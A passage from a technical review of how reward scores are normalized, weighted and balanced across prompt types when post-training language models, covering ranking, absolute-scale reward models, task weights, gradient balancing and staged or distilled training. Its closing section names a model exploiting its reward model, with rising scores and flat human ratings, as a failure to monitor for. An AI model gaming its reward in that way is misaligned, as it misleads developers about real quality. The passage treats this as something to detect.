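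The ranks also lose resolution as the model improves. A response that beats all 100 samples gets a rank of 1, however good it is. With beta at 0.1, about 10 per cent of the ideal model's responses would lie above the starting model's 99th percentile. With beta at 0.01, the lowest value that Balashankar and colleagues tried, 63 per cent would lie above it, and ranks based on 100 samples would hardly distinguish between those responses.

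The larger drawback is that ranks discard the strength of preferences. The ranks have the same spread whether everyone agrees which responses to a prompt are better or opinion is almost evenly split. Like dividing by the standard deviation, ranking magnifies trivial differences. It also loses the relative distances between scores within a prompt, turning 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 9 into evenly spaced numbers.

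Balashankar and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the reward model only has to rank the responses correctly. They have a point, since the gaps between its scores depend partly on how long it trained and how it represents the responses. But where the gaps do reflect agreement between people, using only ranks discards that information.

With pass-or-fail rewards, ranking doesn't equalize the spread across problems at all. Suppose the starting model solves a fraction *p* of its attempts at a problem. By the formula above, a wrong answer gets (1 − *p*)/2 and a correct one gets 1 − *p*/2. The gap is always 0.5, so ranking only halves the original rewards and shifts their average on each problem to 0.5.

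Matrenok and colleagues count ties differently, so a response's calibrated score is the fraction of responses that score no higher than it does. A wrong answer then gets 1 − *p* and a correct one gets 1, so the gap is *p*. On a problem the starting model solves 5 per cent of the time, a correct answer gets only 0.05 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.95 more on a problem it solves 95 per cent of the time. In a mixed run, this rule for ties would give hard maths problems very little weight.

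### Training on an absolute scale

A developer can also train the reward model on labels that already share a common scale, instead of correcting the scores afterwards. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives such labels from real conversations with chatbots. A language model read the user's message after each response and judged how satisfied the user was with that response. Dropping ambiguous cases left about 186,000 responses, with labels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

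Their reward model, WildReward, uses *ordinal regression*. For each response it estimates the probability that the label *s* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(s > k \mid x, y)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 2.7. As with numerical ratings, the labels fix the level.

To test whether scores were comparable across prompts, Peng and colleagues collected 948 more responses that users had received well or badly. They measured how often a well-received response scored higher than a badly received one, including pairs from different conversations. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on preference pairs. But it had an advantage, because its training data came from the same kind of conversations and nearly the same labelling process as the test labels.

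Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more independent test. Their protocol, Poolwise, puts responses to many prompts into one pool, keeps the 30 per cent with the highest scores and averages their human ratings. On HelpSteer, where ratings run from 0 to 4, WildReward's selection averaged 3.24. Selections by the six ordinary reward models in the earlier table averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, so WildReward had no advantage.

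User satisfaction is also a poor measure for requests that a model should refuse, because users often complain about justified refusals. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3 per cent of the data. The table shows the effect of these corrections on a 4-billion-parameter version of the reward model, measured as the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the right response.

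| Training data | Sensitive requests, where refusing is right | Harmless requests, where helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected labels | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without the corrections | 28.5 | 97.0 |

An absolute scale is therefore only as good as its labels for each type of prompt. A satisfaction scale could give all refusals low scores, and a few hundred labels can determine whether a refusal scores above or below a harmful answer.

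To train a language model with WildReward, Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and applied direct preference optimization to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This uses only the order of scores within a prompt, so it does not test whether scores are comparable across prompts. The trained model averaged 62.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 60.4 for one trained with ArmoRM and 58.1 before training.

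*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses an absolute scale in reinforcement learning. Its judge reads a solution to a maths problem and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The reward is this probability, adjusted with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled solutions so that about 80 per cent of the answers given 0.8 should be correct.

The trainer subtracts each prompt's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so prompts with larger gaps between rewards have more influence on training. If the judge can't separate the right answers to a problem from the wrong ones, it should give them all similar probabilities, and the problem will have little influence.

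A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 72.2 to 76.8 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76.9 per cent when trained with the true answers. Random rewards added only 0.65 points. On problems that the model mostly failed, however, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while only 17 per cent of the answers were correct, so a fit that is right on average can still be wrong for a whole class of prompts. The experiment covered only mathematics, so it doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 could mean the same for a proof and a poem.

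### Levels can carry information

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether teaching a reward model the right level for each prompt helps. They trained three versions of a reward model on ratings: one with each prompt's correct average, one with the averages shuffled between prompts, and one with no penalty for errors in the average. They trained each version five times, with matched starting points, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, and tested on 1,123 other prompts.

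With 1.7 billion parameters, the version trained on correct averages selected responses that people rated 0.118 points higher than the no-penalty version's selections and 0.111 points higher than the shuffled version's. With 0.6 billion parameters, the advantages were 0.095 and 0.122 points. At both sizes, the version trained on correct averages did better than each of the other two in every matched pair of runs.

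Ranking within a prompt matters more for reinforcement learning with a baseline for each prompt, but the results on this conflict. On HelpSteer, the larger version with no penalty ranked pairs slightly more accurately than the version with correct averages (76.1 per cent against 75.3). When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on HelpSteer2 pairs instead, the version with correct averages was more accurate (68.1 per cent against 65.0).

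The researchers then removed levels from the scores of finished reward models. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they had two small language models write twelve reference responses, then subtracted the references' mean score from the scores of the prompt's four rated responses. This can't change the ranking within any prompt, but it did change which 454 of the 1,512 responses scored highest overall.

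| Reward model | Change in average rating of the selection | Share of the selection replaced | Average rating of responses removed | Average rating of responses added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.333 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.264 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.150 | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | −0.148 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 |
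| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | −0.128 | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.066 | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 |

All six selections got worse. A random selection would average 2.83, so the first model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection. The three models trained on pairs (both Skywork models and Tulu-3) lost more on average than the three trained on ratings. Their score levels evidently carried information about quality, even though the pairwise loss does not constrain those levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5's and Claude Haiku 5.5's selections also got worse, by 0.098 and 0.215 points.

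The loss also appears on measures other than helpfulness ratings. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, subtracting reference means lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. For five of the six models, the selected news summaries also covered less of the important content.

Some of the damage may come from the references rather than from removing the level. The references were two to three times as long as the rated responses, and six from a third language model did less damage than six from either of the original two. But subtracting only part of the mean didn't help. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half the prompts to choose what fraction to subtract on the other half, the best fraction was almost always zero. Weighting the level and the differences within a prompt separately brought no clear improvement either.

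Removing levels should cost less on a dataset like HelpSteer2, where human ratings barely differ between prompts.

Raw scores don't have a fixed meaning across datasets. A threshold that kept 30 per cent of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 per cent on the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. A developer who wants the best 30 per cent would have to set a new threshold for each dataset.

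These experiments select data, so responses to different prompts compete for places. They don't compete in reinforcement learning with a baseline for each prompt, so removing the level need not do the same harm there. Even for selection, the effect on a trained model is unknown. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on data selected with raw scores and another on data selected after subtraction. Judges had no preference between the two. But each won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the model before this training, so the test was unlikely to detect a difference between the datasets.

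## How much should each kind of prompt count?

Every way of turning scores into updates gives each type of prompt some weight, even if the developer leaves the scores unchanged. Normalizing the scores changes these weights, but it doesn't make them match how much the developer cares about each type, and the original weights didn't either. Developers who want particular weights have to set them, for example by multiplying the updates, choosing how many prompts of each type to use, or training on each type separately.

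### One batch, several sets of weights

The invented batch below has one prompt of each type. Each prompt has two possible responses, and the model gives each one half the time. The last three columns show each prompt's share of the total gap between better and worse responses under three methods.

| Prompt | Scores | Subtract the prompt's mean | Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation | Sigmoid against the weaker response |
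|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0, 8 | 53% | 25% | 31% |
| Factual | 2, 6 | 27% | 25% | 30% |
| Refusal | 5, 7 | 13% | 25% | 24% |
| Creative | 3.5, 4.5 | 7% | 25% | 15% |

Subtracting the mean keeps the original gaps of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation or replacing scores with ranks makes the gaps equal, and ranking gives every prompt the values 0.25 and 0.75. The sigmoid makes the gaps more similar but not equal. It gives the weaker response 0.5 and the better one between 0.73 and 0.9997, so the coding and factual prompts have almost equal gaps.

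These shares match the shares of the update only if the prompts are alike in other ways. When a prompt has two equally likely responses, its expected gradient is a quarter of the score gap times the difference between the responses' log-probability gradients. If that difference has the same length on every prompt, the gradients after subtracting the mean have lengths in the ratio 8:4:2:1. Coding then accounts for 75 per cent of the total squared length, and the poem for 1 per cent.

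If we add a second coding prompt with scores of 3 and 5, the two coding prompts have spreads of 4 and 1, so the standard deviation for the coding task is √8.5, or about 2.9.

| Prompt | Subtract the prompt's mean | Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation | Divide by the task's σ instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 0 and 8 | 47% | 20% | 29% |
| Coding, 3 and 5 | 12% | 20% | 7% |
| Factual | 24% | 20% | 21% |
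| Refusal | 12% | 20% | 21% |
| Creative | 6% | 20% | 21% |

Normalizing by task keeps the 4:1 ratio between the coding prompts, while dividing within each prompt removes it. Coding's share of the total rises from a quarter to 36 per cent with the first method and 40 per cent with the second, because the batch now has more coding prompts.

### Does a larger gap deserve more weight?

One argument for leaving the gaps alone is that they may reflect how serious a mistake is. A program that crashes is useless, while the weaker of two poems may be only a little duller. If the reward model scores a working program and a crashing one eight times as far apart as the two poems, equalizing the spreads removes a sensible distinction between a serious mistake and a minor one. Equalizing also gives a quarter of the update to the difference between the poems, which may be mostly noise.

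The argument against weighting prompts by their score gaps is that gaps learned from preference data reflect how much annotators agree, not how much the prompt matters. Annotators may split over whether to answer a question about drug doses, though a wrong decision could hurt someone. In the invented batch, the refusal prompt has a quarter of the coding prompt's gap, but few people would call a harmful answer a quarter as bad as a broken program. With rule-based rewards, the gap is whatever a developer chose.

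Comparing reward gaps is probably more informative between prompts of the same type than between prompts of different types, because two coding prompts, for example, usually share the same tests or annotators. This favors normalizing within each type and then setting the weights of the types by hand. The weights should reflect how much errors matter and how reliable the scores are, neither of which the reward model's scale measures directly.

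### Task weights and prompt counts

The simplest tool is a *task weight*, a number that multiplies the advantages for all prompts of one type. The weight has to be applied after any division by the standard deviation, because that division would otherwise cancel it.

In a run with a KL penalty, the effect of a weight also depends on what it multiplies. Doubling only the advantages for coding prompts halves the penalty's effective coefficient, beta, for coding. If the weight instead doubles the whole coding loss, including the penalty, the best policy for each coding prompt stays the same, and the weight changes only how fast the model learns and which kind of prompt takes priority when two kinds conflict.

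Doubling the number of coding prompts changes the expected update as much as doubling their weight, with half the variance, but the model has to write twice as many coding responses. The two methods can also lead to different results over a whole run. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) compared them in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing the loss weights on a fixed stream of data gave a wider range of good trade-offs between domains than changing the data mixture. Nobody has shown that this carries over to reinforcement learning.

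A type's share of the prompts can also differ greatly from its share of the update. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. Their 3-billion-parameter student learned from three specialist teachers, one each for maths, code and instruction following. Instruction following supplied 20.3 per cent of the prompts but only 0.99 per cent of the tokens in the gradient, because its responses were short. The student scored 6.2 points lower on instruction following than a student trained on that alone, while the corresponding gap for maths was 1.9 points.

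They then balanced the token shares, shifted training towards domains where the student still differed most from its teacher, and updated the training signal more often. The student recovered 83.4 per cent of the specialists' improvement, up from 35.6 per cent. Simply normalizing the rewards had made training collapse at step 74, because it directed too much of the update to domains the student had already learned.

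Reinforcement learning can have the same imbalance if the trainer averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. With equal numbers of 200-token factual answers and 8,000-token programs, the programs make up 98 per cent of the tokens.

Speed and filtering change the mixture too. *MintAct* (2026) trains one model to operate phones and desktop computers, and discards groups with identical scores, as DAPO does. Each domain's share of the training data is then proportional to how quickly it produces groups times the fraction of those groups with mixed scores. If phone tasks finished five times as fast as desktop tasks, and half of the phone groups had mixed scores compared with a quarter of the desktop groups, an intended 50:50 split would become 10:1. *MintAct* limits this imbalance by pausing a domain when it gets a full batch ahead of the slowest one.

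*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) instead samples more from domains that have fallen behind their target weights. After 683,000 responses, the average deviation from the targets was 0.027 percentage points. But the targets apply to completed responses, so later filtering could still shift the mixture.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, count only the prompts left after filtering. If the trainer has recently discarded a fraction ρ of a task's groups, their sampler multiplies that task's sampling rate by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a cap. For example, if three-quarters of a task's groups are discarded because their scores are identical, the sampler draws four times as many prompts for that task. It keeps drawing until it meets the target or runs out of attempts.

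### Weights that follow progress

Fixed weights can go out of date as the model learns, so some developers adjust them during training. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a model to use graphical interfaces, draws some tasks according to the original mixture and the rest from domains where the model has recently had low success. *PAC* (2026) favors tasks with large advantages and rising rewards, and reached the same average accuracy as simpler methods in fewer steps.

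Ramesh and colleagues increase the weight of tasks that have low rewards and are improving slowly. When they considered only the lowest reward, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time and the model learned little about the others. In a test with nine puzzle tasks, one setting of the full method raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 points over GRPO and 6 points over DAPO, but lowered average accuracy. The developer has to choose how much the weakest task should matter compared with the average.

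These methods compare scores between tasks, which makes sense when every score is the fraction of correct answers but is risky with a learned reward model. In the invented batch, the refusal prompt has a mean of 6 and the others have means of 4. A sampler that favors low-scoring types would pick refusal prompts less often, even if their mean were higher only because the reward model added a constant to their scores. Subtracting each prompt's mean when computing advantages doesn't prevent this, because the sampler uses the raw scores. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that how their method behaves without verifiable rewards is an open question, and *PAC* also used only verifiable rewards.

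Sampling by variance has a similar problem with spread. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes a method that favors prompts whose rewards have high variance. With pass-or-fail rewards, this picks prompts of medium difficulty. But in the invented batch, the first coding prompt has 64 times the variance of the poem, whatever their difficulty. The paper also found that choosing prompts by difficulty alone was not enough for strong test results, because the variety of problems and their relevance to the goal mattered too.

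Limits on the weights reduce the damage from a bad signal. *Vero* (2026), a method for training visual reasoning, tested several ways of favoring some domains over others, but never gave the most favored domain more than 1.6 times the share of the least favored.

### Balancing the gradients

Equal advantages can still produce very unequal gradients, so Wu, Samanta and colleagues call for methods that correct the gradients directly. A trainer can compute a separate gradient for each type of prompt and rescale the gradients to the same length before adding them.

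A small update along the sum of two gradients changes the reward for creative prompts in proportion to

$$g_{\text{creative}} \cdot (g_{\text{creative}} + g_{\text{coding}}) = \|g_{\text{creative}}\|^2 + \|g_{\text{creative}}\|\,\|g_{\text{coding}}\|\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between them. If the gradients have equal lengths, this is never negative, so neither type gets worse. If the coding gradient is eight times as long, as in the invented batch, the poems get worse whenever cos φ is below −1/8, which is an angle of just over 97 degrees. A slight conflict is then enough for coding to undo progress on poems. (With three or more types, equal lengths no longer guarantee that every type improves.)

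*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that maths and chat gradients differed in size and conflicted during mixed training. Models trained on various mixtures of maths and chat consistently did worse than the best specialists, so changing the proportions alone didn't solve the problem.

*One Step, One Lead* (2026) instead has the domains take turns leading. At each update, the leading domain gets a larger weight while the others stay in the batch with smaller weights. The method also corrects the leading domain's updates according to how the last step changed the model's probabilities.

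Scaling the gradients of all prompt types to the same length also favors some types over others, because it enlarges the small gradient of a type the model has nearly mastered and reduces the influence of types with more left to learn. Measuring each type's gradient separately requires extra computation or memory, too.

### Training in stages

Training on one type of prompt at a time avoids mixing different reward scales in the same update. But the order then affects how much each type counts, because later stages can undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

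NVIDIA changed the order of its training stages between models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained on human preferences first, because this made responses less wordy and repetitive, which helped the model reason within a limited length. It then trained on instruction following, maths, code and software engineering. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) put instruction following first. Training on strict instructions could make responses less appealing to people, but later preference training barely affected instruction following, so this order protected both. The second paper says the best order depends on the model.

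One stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* mixed three types of prompt: 55 per cent multiple-choice science questions, 30 per cent tool use and 15 per cent structured output. Training on one type didn't reduce performance on the others, and their responses took similar amounts of time to generate and check. The developers trained on long documents in a separate stage because adding other domains to it hurt unrelated skills. Separate stages also allow a different KL coefficient for each type of reward. The developers set it to 0.03 in the preference stage, to protect what the model had learned elsewhere, and to zero in most others.

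According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax did the opposite and mixed reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks in every stage. It did so because training on agent tasks alone risked making the model forget general skills, and training on one domain after another made earlier skills worse. Early stages emphasized reasoning and general tasks, and later ones increased the share of coding and agent tasks. The paper doesn't give the proportions or compare this schedule with a fixed mixture.

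### Training specialists and combining them

Developers can also train a separate specialist for each domain and combine them afterwards. According to Chen and colleagues, one difficulty of training all domains together is that they need different reward models and training settings. *DeepSeek-V4* used more than ten specialists as teachers for one student, and *InfiX-V1* (2026) also distilled its specialists into a single model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a model for a company's internal requests, trained three specialists with GRPO and interpolated between their weights.

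In distillation, the student matches its teachers' probabilities, so the units of the original rewards don't enter its loss. They can still matter indirectly, because a specialist trained on widely spread scores may have moved further from the starting model, leaving the student more to copy. Researchers also still have to decide how much each teacher counts. *DeepSeek-V4* gives each teacher a weight, usually based on its relative importance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* chose interpolation coefficients, including 0.8 for the final merge with its general specialist.

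*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches on the same data. The table shows some of its results, in per cent, for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first row shows results from using a different specialist for each domain, and the average covers eight benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | IFBench (instructions) | BFCL v3 (tools) | Average |
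|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 39.2 | 50.9 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| One mixed run | 45.7 | 51.1 | 37.9 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Merged weights | 41.4 | 51.4 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 53.7 |
| Distillation | 37.1 | 51.1 | 42.8 | 62.2 | 53.2 |

The averages are close despite a large shift from instruction following to maths. Maths, science and code helped one another in mixed training, so each effectively got more training than its share of the prompts suggests. Where a domain got no help from the others, its progress in the mixed run was proportional to the number of its prompts sampled. A developer who wants equal progress might therefore need to give instruction following more than an equal share of the prompts.

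The mixed run used about 60% as much compute as training all the specialists. Merging takes only minutes once the specialists are trained. Distillation also requires trained specialists and adds less than 20% to the compute used to train them, so it uses the most compute overall.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) likewise found that mixed training performed about as well as training specialists and combining them afterwards, and that it used 58.3 per cent of the GPU hours. Unlike the study of maths and chat, it found little interference between domains. Both comparisons covered only maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use, all with verifiable rewards, so they don't show what happens when the mixture also includes learned scores for poems and refusals.

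### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Removes differences in level? | Removes differences in spread? | Information lost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's mean | Yes | No | Which prompts got better responses | Several responses per prompt |
| Also divide by the prompt's standard deviation | Yes | Yes, between all prompts | Size of score gaps across prompts | No further cost |
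| Whiten the raw scores over the batch | No, only shifts the overall mean | No | Overall scale | Almost none |
| Subtract the prompt's mean, divide by the task's σ | Yes | Between types, not within them | Size of score gaps across types | Labels and enough prompts of each type |
| Sigmoid against a reference | Yes | Partly | Differences far from the reference | A reference for every prompt |
| Ranks among the starting model's responses | Yes | Yes, except with pass-or-fail rewards | Strength of preferences | Around 100 samples per prompt |
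| Task weights | No | Only if chosen to do so | None | Choosing and testing the weights |
| Separate training, then distillation | Between domains | Between domains | Some of the help that domains give each other | Training specialists and a student |

A developer can combine several of these methods, for example by subtracting each prompt's mean reward, dividing by the task's standard deviation and then applying a task weight.

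### What to log for each type

Averages over a whole batch don't show how much each type of prompt counts, so developers need to log some quantities separately for each type, including the mean score and the spread. They should compute both from the raw scores, before any normalization. The σ that Lv and colleagues compute for each task is a suitable measure of spread because it leaves out differences in score level.

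The gradient norm should include the normalization and any weights. Measuring it may require a separate backward pass for each type of prompt, so a developer might do it only every 50 steps or so. Wu, Samanta and colleagues track the squared norm, because a small step along a type's own gradient raises that type's objective by roughly the step size times the squared norm.

The KL divergence from the starting model is worth measuring separately for each type of prompt, even in a run without a KL penalty. Each type also needs a measure of quality not used in training, such as hidden unit tests for code or blind human ratings for poems. Refusals need two measures: the share of harmful requests the model answers and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

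These numbers are most useful together. If the reward scores and the divergence for poems keep rising while human ratings stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the reward model, and giving poems a larger weight would make this worse. If factual questions have a small gradient and accuracy has stalled at 60 per cent, giving them a larger weight may help. If accuracy is already 99 per cent, the small gradient is not a problem.
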